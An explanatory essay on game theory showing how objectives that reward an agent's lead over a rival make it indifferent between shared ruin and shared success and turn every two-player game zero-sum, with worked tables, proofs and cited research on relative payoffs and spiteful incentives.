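# Objectives that reward an agent's lead over a rival, and why they rate shared catastrophe the same as shared success

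## What does it mean to score an agent by its lead over a rival?

An agent is anything that chooses among actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a firm, a country or a computer program. Whoever sets the goal can score the agent by how well it does, or by how much better it does than a rival, as when a company tells its sales team to outsell a competitor or a government decides to keep a larger fleet than its neighbour. Both ways of scoring often favour the same actions, since doing well is a common way of getting ahead. They can favour different actions when something good or bad would happen to both sides at once.

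An agent and its rival might end up with (100, 100), (0, 0) or (-100, -100), where the agent's result comes first, 100 stands for a flourishing society and -100 for a ruined one. The agent's lead is zero in all three, so an agent that pursues only its lead has no reason to prefer shared flourishing to shared ruin. It would even choose shared ruin over (99, 100), where both do very well but the rival is one point ahead. People who tell an agent to maximize its lead probably assume that it also wants to be well off, and a human subordinate would probably guess this, but an agent that pursues its stated goal literally considers only the lead.

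### Some game theory

Game theory studies choices whose results also depend on what other parties choose. It uses a number called a payoff to represent how well an outcome serves one party. If a prisoner cares only about staying out of jail, a five-year sentence can have a payoff of -5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* stresses that payoffs can reflect whatever a party cares about, selfish or not, and gives the example of two saints, one who wants to feed the children of Calcutta and another who wants to feed the children of Bogotá.

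A two-player game consists of two players, a list of actions for each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A payoff table sets all this out. The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Police hold two robbers and offer each the same deal. If one confesses and the other refuses, the one who confessed goes free and the other gets ten years. If both confess, each gets five years, and if both refuse, each gets two years for stealing the getaway car. With years in prison counted as negative payoffs, and Player I's payoff written first, the table is:

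| | Player II confesses | Player II refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Player I confesses | -5, -5 | 0, -10 |
| Player I refuses | -10, 0 | -2, -2 |

An action is dominant if it is best for a player whatever the other player does. Confessing is dominant for Player I, who gets -5 instead of -10 if Player II confesses, and 0 instead of -2 if Player II refuses. The same holds for Player II.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Both players confessing is a Nash equilibrium here, because whoever switched to refusing would go from five years to ten. Some games have more than one Nash equilibrium. In a game the encyclopedia calls Hi-lo, two players each get 10 if both pick the first option, 1 if both pick the second, and nothing if their picks differ. Each matching pair is a Nash equilibrium, but both players prefer the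 first.

An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no available alternative makes one party better off without making another worse off. The outcome in which both prisoners confess is not Pareto-efficient, because each would serve three fewer years if both refused. An efficient outcome can still be unfair. The outcome in which one prisoner goes free and the other serves ten years is Pareto-efficient, because every alternative would put the free one in jail.

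In a zero-sum game, the players' payoffs add to zero in every outcome. In matching pennies, for example, two people each show a coin, and one wins a penny from the other if the faces match and loses a penny to the other if they differ. Since one player's gain is always the other's loss, their preferences are exactly opposed, and The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics concludes that they have nothing to cooperate about. The Prisoner's Dilemma is not zero-sum, because both prisoners would prefer two years each to five.

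### The difference objective

An agent's lead is its own payoff minus its rival's, and it is negative when the agent is behind:

D = own payoff − rival's payoff

The difference objective is an instruction to maximize D, the agent's lead over its rival, or a reward for doing so. The agent's absolute payoff is its own payoff before the rival's is subtracted. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who confesses while the other refuses has a lead of 0 − (−10) = 10 years, and the player who refuses has a lead of −10. The lead is zero whether both confess or both refuse.

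Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010), in *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games*, give a formal version for symmetric games, in which both players have the same actions and the same payoffs from them. If π(x, y) is the payoff to a player who chooses x against an opponent who chooses y, that player's relative payoff is

Δ(x, y) = π(x, y) − π(y, x).

Replacing every payoff π with the lead Δ gives what economists call the relative payoff game, or difference game. This game is always zero-sum, even when the original game was not.

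Different games can have the same difference game, as the three economists remark, so subtracting payoffs can hide large differences between games. Suppose the police raise the sentence for two refusals from two years each to fifty years each. The prisoners are much worse off in that outcome, but every lead in the table stays the same. In Hi-lo, both players get the same payoff in every outcome, so every lead is zero, and a player with the difference objective has no reason to aim for 10 instead of nothing.

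Engineers have trained real systems on rewards of this form. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes how OpenAI trained a program to play *Dota 2*, a video game in which two teams of five characters, called heroes, fight until one side wins. The program earned small rewards during play, such as 0.006 for each unit of gold, and the engineers subtracted the enemy heroes' average reward from each hero's reward. If every hero on both teams collects 1,000 gold, each earns 6 and then loses 6, for a net reward of zero (leaving aside a further adjustment for how long the match has lasted). *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a similar subtraction in training for one-on-one matches in the same genre. The subtraction suits both contests because only one side can win, and extra gold for everybody brings neither side closer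 to winning.

### One scale for two parties

Subtracting one party's payoff from another's looks harmless, but it asks more of the numbers than game theorists usually ask.

Scoring an agent by its lead requires payoffs whose sizes are meaningful, but in many games only their order matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy writes the prisoners' payoffs as 4 for going free, 3 for two years, 2 for five years and 0 for ten, and these numbers express only a ranking. Replacing Player II's 2 with a 1 would preserve that ranking. But if both players confessed, their payoffs would then be 2 and 1 instead of 2 and 2, and Player I would gain a one-point lead through a change of notation.

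John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, gave the sizes of payoffs meaning by working them out from a party's choices among gambles. If someone is indifferent between a sure thing and an even chance of the best or the worst outcome, the sure thing's payoff is halfway between the payoffs of those two outcomes. This method fixes one party's payoffs up to a choice of unit and zero point, much as temperature can be in Celsius or Fahrenheit. It doesn't let us compare one party's unit with another's.

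Ordinary game theory doesn't need to compare one player's payoffs with another's. *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best-Response Sets* (2021) restates the standard result that multiplying all of one player's payoffs by the same positive number changes neither player's best responses, so the Nash equilibria stay the same. This holds because each player chooses by comparing only its own payoffs. Doubling all of Player II's payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, leaves confessing dominant for both players.

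A player with the difference objective, by definition, compares its own payoff with its rival's. Duersch and colleagues call this an important conceptual difference between relative payoff games and zero-sum games in general, because the general theory of zero-sum games does not assume that players compare payoffs between persons. Two chess players, for example, want opposite results, and we can analyse their game without asking whether the winner's joy is as large as the loser's disappointment.

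We can see how much depends on the comparison by changing only the units of the rival's payoff in the three outcomes at the start.

| Outcome in the original units | Lead | Lead with the rival's numbers doubled | Lead with the rival's numbers halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| (100, 100) | 0 | -100 | 50 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (-100, -100) | 0 | 100 | -50 |

The rival has the same preferences and would make the same choices in every column. But an agent with the difference objective is indifferent among the outcomes under the original numbers, ranks shared ruin first when the rival's numbers double, and ranks shared flourishing first when they halve.

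The same goes for the idea of an equal loss, meaning a loss of the same size to both sides, which leaves the lead unchanged. In the original units, a disaster that costs each side 50 is an equal loss. With the rival's numbers doubled, that disaster costs the agent 50 and the rival 100, and the agent comes out 50 ahead. To keep its lead where it was, the agent would now have to lose 100 for every 50 that the rival loses on the old scale. (Moving the rival's zero point is less serious. It raises or lowers every lead by the same amount, so the agent ranks outcomes as before.)

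The agent rates shared ruin and shared success alike when both sides lose or gain equal amounts on the scale the objective uses, and somebody has to choose that scale. The choice is easy when both sides' results come in a common unit, such as points in a game or money in two firms' accounts. OpenAI's engineers could likewise apply one list of rewards to both teams. No such list exists for two states with lives, territory and income at stake. Anyone who tells an agent to maximise its lead in a contest like that also decides how to weigh one side's losses against the other's, perhaps without noticing.

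### Self-interest and "difference rewards"

The difference objective is distinct from extreme selfishness, because a purely self-interested agent gives the rival's payoff no weight. Offered a choice between (100, 100) and (90, 20), the self-interested agent takes the first because 100 is more than 90. An agent with the difference objective takes the second, giving up 10 points of its own for a lead of 70. If the choice is between (50, 60) and (50, 10), the self-interested agent has no preference, while the agent with the difference objective prefers the second because its rival gets less.

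Self-interested players also study each other's payoffs, but only to predict what the others will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who says other agents' utilities are relevant "only as information" for this purpose. Suppose we change the Prisoner's Dilemma so that, if Player I refuses to confess, a charity spares Player II the two years for the stolen car. If Player II is going free anyway, the charity pays a sum that Player II values just as highly. Player II's own choice doesn't affect the gift, so its best response to each of Player I's actions stays the same. The gift doesn't change a self-interested Player I's payoffs either. Under the difference objective, however, Player I now scores two points less for refusing than it did before.

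*A dynamic over games drives selfish agents to win-win outcomes* (2019) separates the two motives in the same way. Its self-interested agents choose among games by the payoff they expect in equilibrium. To model agents that care about relative standing, the paper adds an "antisocial" preference for games whose equilibrium maximizes the difference between the players' payoffs.

Wanting a lead is a different motive from wanting a high payoff, even though both can be called self-interest. The pairs of numbers above describe how each side fares before any rivalry is counted, and an agent that maximises the first number will choose differently from one that maximises the gap. If payoffs are instead defined to reflect anything a party cares about, then a party that cares about its lead has its lead as its payoff, which is why the difference game is the game it is really playing. But if an agent's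 payoff already includes some pleasure at the rival's misfortune, subtracting the rival's payoff counts that misfortune twice.

Researchers who train several AI agents together use the term "difference rewards" for a way to share out credit within a team, not for a lead over a rival. If every member receives the team's total result as its reward, a member that did badly is still rewarded for the others' good work, as *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) points out. A difference reward instead compares the team's result with what it would have been without the member being rewarded. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey of the field, credits the idea to Agogino and Tumer (2004). *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents a newer method for teams in which a planner directs several workers. It combines a shared reward with one for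 each member's own contribution, calculated with Shapley values, which average what a member adds over the different groups of teammates it might have joined.

Suppose three robots clear 30 crates from a warehouse, and two of them would have cleared 22 without the third. The third robot's difference reward is 30 − 22 = 8. Nothing it does can change the 22, so it can earn more only by raising the team's total. If it blocks the door and nobody clears any crates, its reward falls to −22. Under the difference objective, its score would instead be the number of crates it cleared minus the number a rival cleared. That score would be zero whether each cleared ten crates or neither cleared any.

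## Why does the objective rate shared ruin and shared success the same?

Ten crates each and no crates each give the same score because the ten enters the subtraction twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Any other number would cancel in the same way. Let the agent's payoff be a and the rival's payoff be b, and add some amount t to both. The new lead is

(a + t) − (b + t) = a − b,

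which is the old lead. The size and sign of t make no difference, so t could be a windfall of 100 for each side or a disaster that costs each side a million. The values of a and b make no difference either. An agent that is far ahead is as unmoved by an equal loss as one that is far behind.

Losses are often unequal, of course. If a disaster costs the agent L and the rival R, the lead becomes

(a − L) − (b − R) = (a − b) + (R − L),

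so it changes by R − L. An agent with the difference objective judges every disaster by this one number. It needs to know which side loses more and by how much, and it can ignore how much either side loses in total.

### Lines of equal value

We can plot outcomes on a graph, with the agent's payoff a on the horizontal axis and the rival's payoff b on the vertical axis. All the outcomes with the same lead D lie on the line b = a − D, which has a slope of 1. The line for a lead of zero runs through (-100, -100), (0, 0) and (100, 100). The line for a lead of 10 runs through (-90, -100), (10, 0) and (110, 100). An agent with the difference objective is indifferent among the points on a line and prefers lines further to the right.

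A purely self-interested agent has vertical lines instead, because it cares only about its own payoff. An agent that wants the largest combined payoff has lines that slope downwards, since one side's gain can make up for the other's loss. For both agents, the path from (0, 0) to (100, 100) crosses many lines, and every step is an improvement. For the agent with the difference objective, the whole path lies on a single line, so it rates every point the same.

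### What the parties share and what divides them

There is another way to see what the subtraction removes. Any pair of payoffs is the sum of a part that is the same for both parties and a part that one party gains at the other's expense:

(a, b) = ((a + b)/2, (a + b)/2) + ((a − b)/2, (b − a)/2).

For example, (100, 60) is (80, 80) plus (20, −20). This split is unique. If (a, b) = (s, s) + (d, −d), then a = s + d and b = s − d, so s = (a + b)/2 and d = (a − b)/2. The lead, a − b, equals 2d and doesn't depend on s. If both sides lose t, s falls by t and d stays the same, so the lead doesn't change.

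*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) applies this split to whole games. In one example, two hot-dog vendors each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. The first vendor makes $3 per customer and the second makes $1. If they choose the same place, they divide the customers equally.

| First vendor, second vendor | Profits | Shared part (s) | Dividing part (d) | First vendor's lead (2d) |
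|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport, airport | 120, 40 | 80 | 40 | 80 |
| Airport, beach | 240, 200 | 220 | 20 | 40 |
| Beach, airport | 600, 80 | 340 | 260 | 520 |
| Beach, beach | 300, 100 | 200 | 100 | 200 |

Kalai and Kalai need both parts to work out what the vendors should agree to if they can sign a contract and pay each other. The shared part is largest, at $340, when the first vendor takes the beach and the second takes the airport, so they should choose those locations. The dividing part determines the payment between them. Played as a separate zero-sum game, it is worth $100 to the first vendor, who should therefore end up with $340 + $100 = $440, while the second gets $340 − $100 = $240. To reach those totals, the first vendor earns $600 and pays the second $160.

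Kalai and Kalai's longer paper, *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (2011), describes the dividing part as a hypothetical "relative advantage game", in which each player shows how far it could outplay the other. It compares this game to a "difference game" that John Nash used in 1953. Kalai and Kalai use the contest as one step in calculating a fair deal, but an agent with the difference objective treats it as the whole problem. If a storm took $500 from each vendor wherever they stood, every number in the shared column would fall by 500, and the last two columns would not change.

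The contract solution assumes that the parties measure payoffs in money and value a gamble at its average payout. The split itself is arithmetic, so it needs only a common scale for payoffs, and it also works with more than two players. Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2016), in *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games*, write any game as the sum of a game in which every player gets the average payoff and a zero-sum game in which each player gets their own payoff minus that average.

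### No limit on the price of a lead

So far the agent has only been indifferent to shared losses. If a shared loss would increase its lead, the agent will accept that loss, however large it is.

Starting from (a, b), if the agent gains a small amount ε and both sides lose M, the result is (a + ε − M, b − M). The agent's lead rises from a − b to a − b + ε for every positive ε and every M. With ε = 1 and M = 1,000,000, the agent prefers (-999,899, -999,900) to (100, 100).

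Most trade-offs aren't like this. Someone who likes both money and free time will give up some evenings for a higher salary, but at some point the next evening isn't worth it. An agent with the difference objective has no such point, because the shared loss has no weight at all on its side of the scales. (An agent that subtracts only part of its rival's payoff does have one.)

*Unbeatable Imitation* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) gives an example of how bad this trade-off can be. It studies a player who maximises the sum of its leads over many rounds against an imitator, who copies the player's last action whenever that action earned more than the imitator's own. One of the games is chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. Both get 3 if both swerve and 0 if both go straight. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4.

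Suppose the imitator starts by swerving. A player who wants a high payoff of its own should swerve forever, as the three economists point out, and both then get 3 in every round. A player who maximises its leads would rather go straight once. It gets 4 to the imitator's 1, a lead of 3, and from then on the imitator goes straight too. The player can't get the imitator to swerve again by swerving itself, because it would earn less than the imitator, who would have no reason to copy it. So the player also keeps going straight, and both get 0 in every later round.

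Over 100 rounds, constant swerving gives (300, 300), and going straight from the first round gives (4, 1). The lead-maximising player prefers (4, 1) because its lead is 3 rather than 0. It could also wait and go straight only in the last round, which would give (301, 298). Waiting would earn each side 297 more points, but the lead would still be 3, so the player has no reason to wait.

A related problem comes up in tournaments between computer programs. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld imagines a contest in which players occasionally get a chance to secretly make an opponent lose 100 points without losing any themselves. A player who wants points has no reason to do this, but one who wants a high ranking does, and would even give up a little of its own score for the chance. A narrow win counts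 as much as a wide one in a ranking, whereas the difference objective rewards every extra point of margin, so an agent with that objective would give up as many as 99 points to make its rival lose 100.

Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it wants to frustrate others' preferences as an end in itself. They argue that such an agent is less averse to destructive conflict, because the rival's losses partly make up for its own. Under the difference objective, the rival's losses fully make up for the agent's, so a conflict that destroys the same amount on both sides leaves the agent's score unchanged.

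### A gamble

In practice nobody offers an agent a certain catastrophe in exchange for a one-point lead. A risky plan is more realistic. Suppose both sides are at (0, 0) and the agent has a plan with a 50% chance of success. If it succeeds, the outcome is (1, 0), and if it fails, both sides lose M. The expected lead, which is the average of the possible leads weighted by their probabilities, is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

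M doesn't appear in the result, because failure means a lead of −M − (−M) = 0. The expected payoffs look very different:

| Loss to each side on failure (M) | Agent's expected payoff | Rival's expected payoff | Expected lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | -0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | -49.5 | -50 | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | -499,999.5 | -500,000 | 0.5 |

Doing nothing has an expected lead of zero, so the agent acts in every row. It would act even if the chance of success were one in a million, because an expected lead of 0.000001 is still more than zero.

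Caution about its lead gives an agent no reason to decline this plan. A risk-averse agent might prefer a certain lead of 0.4 to an even chance of 0 or 1, but this plan puts none of its lead at risk. At worst, the lead stays at zero. To decline, the agent would have to be cautious about its absolute payoff, and the difference objective gives it no reason to be.

Economists have found a milder version of this in executive pay. *Incentive Pay and Systemic Risk* (Albuquerque, Cabral and Guedes, 2018) models two firms whose chief executives' pay rises with their own firm's return and falls with the rival's. Each executive divides the firm's assets between two investments with the same expected return and risk, one that only that firm can make and one of a type open to the whole industry. If the industry-wide investment fails, it tends to fail for both firms, so the rival's loss offsets part of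 the effect on the executive's pay. Executives who dislike risk therefore put more of the firm's money there, which makes the two firms more likely to fail together.

The paper's formula for how much pay varies gives a sense of the size of the effect. Suppose the two firms' industry-wide investments had a correlation of 0.9. If the rival's return counted against an executive's pay as much as the executive's own return counted toward it, each executive would put about 91% of the assets into the industry-wide investment. If pay ignored the rival, each would put in 50%. These numbers are only illustrative, because in the model the shareholders decide how much weight the rival's return gets. The executives in the model want steady pay and aren't gambling for a lead, and the model isn't evidence of what real executives do. But the mechanism is the same as in the table above, because a loss common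 to both sides mostly disappears from the score.

### Equal losses and levelling losses

The equal losses discussed above take the same amount from both sides. Many catastrophes would instead be levelling losses, which leave both sides with the same low payoff however far apart they were before. A disaster that kills everyone, or destroys everything that either side has, would therefore set the lead to zero.

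| Start | Lead at the start | Lead after each side loses 100 | Lead after both end at (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (110, 100) | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| (100, 100) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (100, 110) | -10 | -10 | 0 |

For an agent that starts ahead, at (110, 100), the destruction of everything is exactly as bad as its rival catching up at (110, 110), because either outcome erases its lead of 10. This gives the agent only a weak reason to avoid ruin. It would choose a plan with a 10% chance of a lead of 110 and a 90% chance of (0, 0) over keeping its lead of 10, because the plan's expected lead is 11.

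An agent that starts behind its rival, at (100, 110), does better under the objective if both end at (0, 0), because its lead rises from -10 to 0. It therefore prefers shared ruin to staying where it is. It would even prefer ruin to gaining nine points without its rival losing any, because at (109, 110) its lead would still be -1.

Some losses fall between the two types. A disaster that halves both payoffs turns (100, 110) into (50, 55) and changes the lead from -10 to -5. A proportional loss like this takes more from the side that has more, so it narrows the gap.

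A similar problem arises in debates about equality. Some egalitarians hold that inequality is bad in itself, whatever its effects. Derek Parfit (2012) states the levelling down objection to their view in *Another Defence of the Priority View*. The objection is that these egalitarians must accept that it would be in one way better if everyone became much worse off, as long as all ended up equally badly off. In his example, some people see well and others are partly blind, and then everyone goes completely blind. Parfit thinks the objection has considerable force but isn't decisive.

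The agent at (100, 110) is in the position Parfit describes, since everyone loses and the better off lose more. But an egalitarian dislikes a gap whichever side is ahead, while the agent welcomes a gap in its own favour. Most egalitarians also care how well off people are, so they can say that universal blindness is better in one way but much worse overall. The difference objective includes only the gap, so it has no other value that could outweigh it.

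### Would a tie-break solve the problem?

A tie-break would remove this indifference. The agent would still maximise its lead, but when two outcomes gave the same lead, it would choose the one with the higher payoff for itself. It would then rank (100, 100) above (0, 0), and (0, 0) above (-100, -100), which is the order we want in these cases.

But the tie-break applies only when the leads are exactly equal. The agent would still choose (-99.99, -100) over (100, 100), because a lead of 0.01 is larger than a lead of zero. It would still take the gamble, because its expected lead is 0.5 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. An agent at (100, 110) would still prefer (0, 0), because its lead would rise from -10 to 0.

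Exact ties are also rare outside simple examples, because an agent that has to estimate payoffs will hardly ever get the same expected lead for two plans. If its estimate for a ruinous plan is higher by 0.0001, even through an error, it chooses the ruinous plan.

We might therefore count leads as tied when they differ by no more than one point. This handles tiny differences, but an extra 1.01 points of lead would still justify any shared loss. It can also make the agent's preferences circular. For example, the outcomes (100, 100), (50, 49.2) and (0, -1.6) have leads of 0, 0.8 and 1.6. The agent prefers (100, 100) to (50, 49.2), because the leads count as tied and 100 is more than 50. It prefers (50, 49.2) to (0, -1.6) for the same reason. But it prefers (0, -1.6) to (100, 100), because those leads are 1.6 apart. Rounding every lead to the nearest whole number would avoid the circularity,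 but then the agent would prefer a lead of 0.51 to a lead of 0.49 however much both sides lost.

A tie-break counts the agent's own payoff only when two outcomes give the agent the same lead. In *Equality and Priority*, Parfit (1997) observes that the principle that inequality is bad doesn't imply that it would be worse for everyone to be equally badly off than equally well off. To explain why it would be worse, he adds the principle that it is better if people are better off. Most people who accept both principles weigh them against each other. They would rather have half the population at 199 and half at 200 than everyone at 150, because the gain in welfare is large and the inequality is slight. Someone who used welfare only to break ties would have to choose 150 for everyone. Likewise, an agent's absolute payoff needs to count all the time, but an agent that always counts it no longer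 has the difference objective.

### Indifference is not a wish for ruin

The proof at the start of this section covers only losses that are equal in the objective's units, which somebody chose. If the agent would lose more than its rival in those units, it has a reason to prevent the loss, as when a disaster would turn (100, 100) into (-100, -50).

The agent has no reason to cause a loss that is equal for both sides. It gains nothing by starting a fire that does the same damage to its own house and its rival's, and if it had to lose an extra point to start the fire, it wouldn't do so unless its rival lost an extra point too. Some games do give the agent a reason to cause ruin, but an equal loss alone isn't enough. But the agent has no reason to put the fire out either. If it would lose one point by calling the fire brigade and its rival would lose nothing, it would let both houses burn.

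## Why does any two-player game become strictly competitive?

Suppose two rival homeowners each have the difference objective, and both their houses are on fire. Neither will pay for the fire brigade alone. Ordinary homeowners would split the fee and save both houses, but these two have no reason to, because each owner's lead would be the same as if both houses burned.

The same difficulty arises in every two-player game when both players pursue their leads. If an outcome gives the players payoffs of u1 and u2, their scores under the difference objective are u1 − u2 and u2 − u1, and

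(u1 − u2) + (u2 − u1) = 0.

The difference game is therefore zero-sum. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026) point out in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* that the proof assumes nothing about the original game. The result holds whether the players started out as enemies or as partners who wanted exactly the same thing.

Few games are zero-sum to begin with. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, generated 1,000 two-player games with random payoffs and found that very few came close to having the same total payoff in every outcome. The difference objective makes all the others zero-sum too.

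### Converting a cooperative game

Duersch and colleagues give a small game that we can convert by hand. Their version has no story, but we can imagine the players as two farmers who share an irrigation channel and can each maintain or neglect it.

| Outcome | Payoffs (I, II) | Player I's lead | Player II's lead | Sum of leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both maintain | 4, 4 | 4 − 4 = 0 | 4 − 4 = 0 | 0 |
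| Only Player I maintains | 1, 2 | 1 − 2 = -1 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0 |
| Only Player II maintains | 2, 1 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 − 2 = -1 | 0 |
| Both neglect | 0, 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |

With the original payoffs, the farmers have nothing to argue about. Maintaining the channel is dominant for each of them, and both get their best result when both do it. In the difference game, the first and last rows are identical, and the only thing left to care about is who neglects the channel while the other maintains it. (Neglecting it is now dominant.)

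### Strict competition

A two-player game is strictly competitive if the players rank its outcomes in opposite orders, so that whenever one prefers x to y, the other prefers y to x. Every difference game is strictly competitive because Player II's lead is always minus Player I's lead. If x gives Player I a larger lead than y does, it gives Player II a smaller one.

The players might also face lotteries over outcomes, either because the world is uncertain or because they choose their actions at random. Players who rank the outcomes in opposite orders may still rank some lotteries the same way. Suppose two parties can settle a dispute in three ways, with payoffs of (3, 0) if the first party wins, (2, 2) if they compromise, and (0, 3) if the second party wins. They rank these outcomes in opposite orders, but both prefer the compromise to a coin toss between the two victories, which gives each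 an expected payoff of only 1.5.

The difference objective removes even this shared interest. The first party's leads are 3, 0 and -3, so the coin toss has an expected lead of zero, the same as the compromise. Negating a quantity also negates its expected value, so Player II's expected lead is always minus Player I's. The players therefore rank all lotteries in opposite orders.

This holds for players who maximise their expected lead. If both disliked taking risks with their leads, they would agree in preferring the compromise to the coin toss, but they still wouldn't care about shared ruin.

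### How strictly competitive and zero-sum games are related

Every zero-sum game is strictly competitive, by the argument above. The converse is almost true. Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2009), in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*, show that if a game with finitely many actions is strictly competitive when players can choose at random, then

Player II's payoff = c − λ × Player I's payoff

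in every outcome, for some constant c and some positive number λ. We can turn such a game into a zero-sum game by changing the units and zero point of one player's payoffs.

For example, *"Zero Sum" is a misnomer* describes a version of matching pennies in which Alice gets 100 if the coins match and Bob gets 1 if they don't. The payoffs add to 100 when the coins match and 1 when they don't, so the game isn't zero-sum as written. But Bob's payoff is always 1 minus a hundredth of Alice's, so their preferences are as opposed as in the usual version.

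Game theorists repeated this result for decades before anyone published a proof. One of the two proofs by Adler and colleagues starts by rescaling Player I's payoffs and Player II's losses so that both run from 0 to 1. Because the game is strictly competitive, the two tables have their highest values in the same cells, and their lowest values in the same cells. Suppose the tables differ somewhere, and take the cell where they differ most. The players can randomise between a highest cell and a lowest cell (sometimes landing in other cells too) so that Player I is indifferent between this lottery and the chosen cell. Player II must then be indifferent as well, so the average difference between the tables in the lottery must equal the difference in the chosen cell. But the lottery sometimes lands on a cell where the tables match, and never on one where they differ more, so its average difference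 must be smaller. This contradiction shows that the tables are the same.

The result depends on lotteries. If we consider only outcomes that involve no chance, the dispute above counts as strictly competitive, but no change of units or zero point makes it zero-sum. *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum* (Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser, 2024) extends the result to a wider class that includes games where players choose from a continuous range of actions.

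The zero-sum proof also assumes that both players compare payoffs at the same exchange rate. If each counted the other's payoff double, both would prefer (-100, -100) to (100, 100), so their interests would no longer be strictly opposed. If each counted it at half, both would prefer (100, 100). Their interests are exactly opposed only when the two rates are reciprocals. For example, if one player counts a unit of its rival's payoff as two of its own, the other must count a unit of its rival's payoff as half of one of its own.

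### Every outcome is Pareto-efficient

In a zero-sum game, any outcome that is better for one player is worse for the other, because their scores always add to zero. Every outcome is therefore Pareto-efficient, including the one in the farmers' difference game where both neglect the channel and get nothing. An outcome of (-100, -100) would also be Pareto-efficient once scored by difference, even if (100, 100) were available.

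Efficiency here is relative to the players' new objectives. In absolute payoffs, (4, 4) is better for both farmers than (0, 0). A treaty that moved them from (0, 0) to (4, 4) would raise both payoffs by four but leave their scores unchanged, so the farmers wouldn't object to it or give up anything to get it.

Adding a side payment doesn't help. If a treaty favours Player I, then Player I can compensate Player II, but each point that changes hands moves Player I's lead down by two and Player II's up by two. The scores still add to zero, so no payment can leave both players ahead of where they started. Player II also has a reason to distrust any treaty that Player I is eager to sign. If Player I wants it because it would raise Player I's score, it must lower Player II's. (Threats are another matter, because a threat can work by making the alternative to a deal worse for one side.)

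### The minimax theorem

Once a two-player game with finitely many actions is zero-sum, von Neumann's minimax theorem applies to it. The theorem states that the game has a number V, called its value, such that Player I can guarantee an expected score of at least V and Player II can hold Player I to at most V. Player I guarantees V by playing a maximin strategy, which is a way of playing, possibly random, whose worst-case expected score is as high as possible.

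In the farmers' difference game, Player I risks a lead of -1 by maintaining the channel and guarantees a lead of at least 0 by neglecting it. Player II can keep that lead from exceeding 0 by neglecting the channel too, so the game's value is 0.

A farmer who applies the same caution to absolute payoffs would do the opposite and maintain the channel, because that guarantees a payoff of at least 1, whereas neglecting it could leave the farmer with 0. Hargreaves Heap and Seven likewise distinguish a person who uses maximin on their own payoffs, perhaps because they believe the world is zero-sum, from one who cares about relative payoffs. The first has an unusual decision rule, while the second has different preferences. The farmers' trouble comes from applying maximin to relative payoffs. Applying it to their own payoffs can even be good for both players, since Hargreaves Heap and Seven find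 games in which two players who do so both do better than in any Nash equilibrium.

The difference game of a symmetric game has a value of zero. If it were worth 5 to Player I, it would also be worth 5 to Player II, who is in the same position, and their scores would add to 10 instead of zero. *Different Forms of Imbalance in Strongly Playable Discrete Games I* (2025) restates the standard result that both players get an expected score of zero in every Nash equilibrium of such a game. Two evenly matched agents who play well can therefore expect a lead of zero, which could come from payoffs of (100, 100) or (-100, -100). In an uneven game, the value can favour one side. For instance, the first hot-dog vendor can guarantee a lead of $200 by going to the beach.

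A player sometimes has to act at random to guarantee the value of the game, as in rock-paper-scissors, where any predictable choice can be beaten. Duersch and colleagues show that a symmetric difference game with finitely many actions has an equilibrium without randomness unless every action loses to some other action. If each player has only the same two actions, those actions can't each lose to the other, so such an equilibrium always exists.

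### Every zero-sum game is a difference game

Duersch and colleagues prove that every symmetric zero-sum game is the difference game of some symmetric game, so subtraction isn't limited to producing mild kinds of zero-sum game. Halving all the payoffs of the zero-sum game gives one such symmetric game. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, suppose the winner gets half a point and the loser loses half a point. The winner's lead is then ½ − (−½) = 1, and the difference game is the usual version with a full point at stake. Halving the payoffs also works for zero-sum games that aren't symmetric.

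Many games besides the halved game have that difference game, because the subtraction removes whatever part of the payoffs the players share. If we added a rule to rock-paper-scissors that both players lose a million points whenever they both choose rock, the difference game would still be ordinary rock-paper-scissors, and players with the difference objective would have no reason to choose rock less often.

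### When only one player wants a lead

If only one player has the difference objective, the game usually isn't strictly competitive. Player I's score is then u1 − u2 and Player II's is u2, so the two add up to u1, which normally varies between outcomes.

If only Player I wants a lead in the farmers' game, the scores are (0, 0) when both neglect the channel and (1, 1) when only Player II maintains it. Both players prefer the second outcome, so they have something to agree on. If both maintained the channel, the scores would move from (0, 0) to (0, 4), which would help Player II without lowering Player I's score.

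Even one player with the difference objective can create a pure conflict. Suppose a project can be small, with payoffs of 10 for Player I and 20 for Player II, or large, with payoffs of 50 and 100. Two self-interested players would both want the large project. If Player I instead wants to maximize its lead over Player II, it prefers the small one, because it would be 10 points behind rather than 50. Player II still wants the large one, so their interests are exactly opposed.

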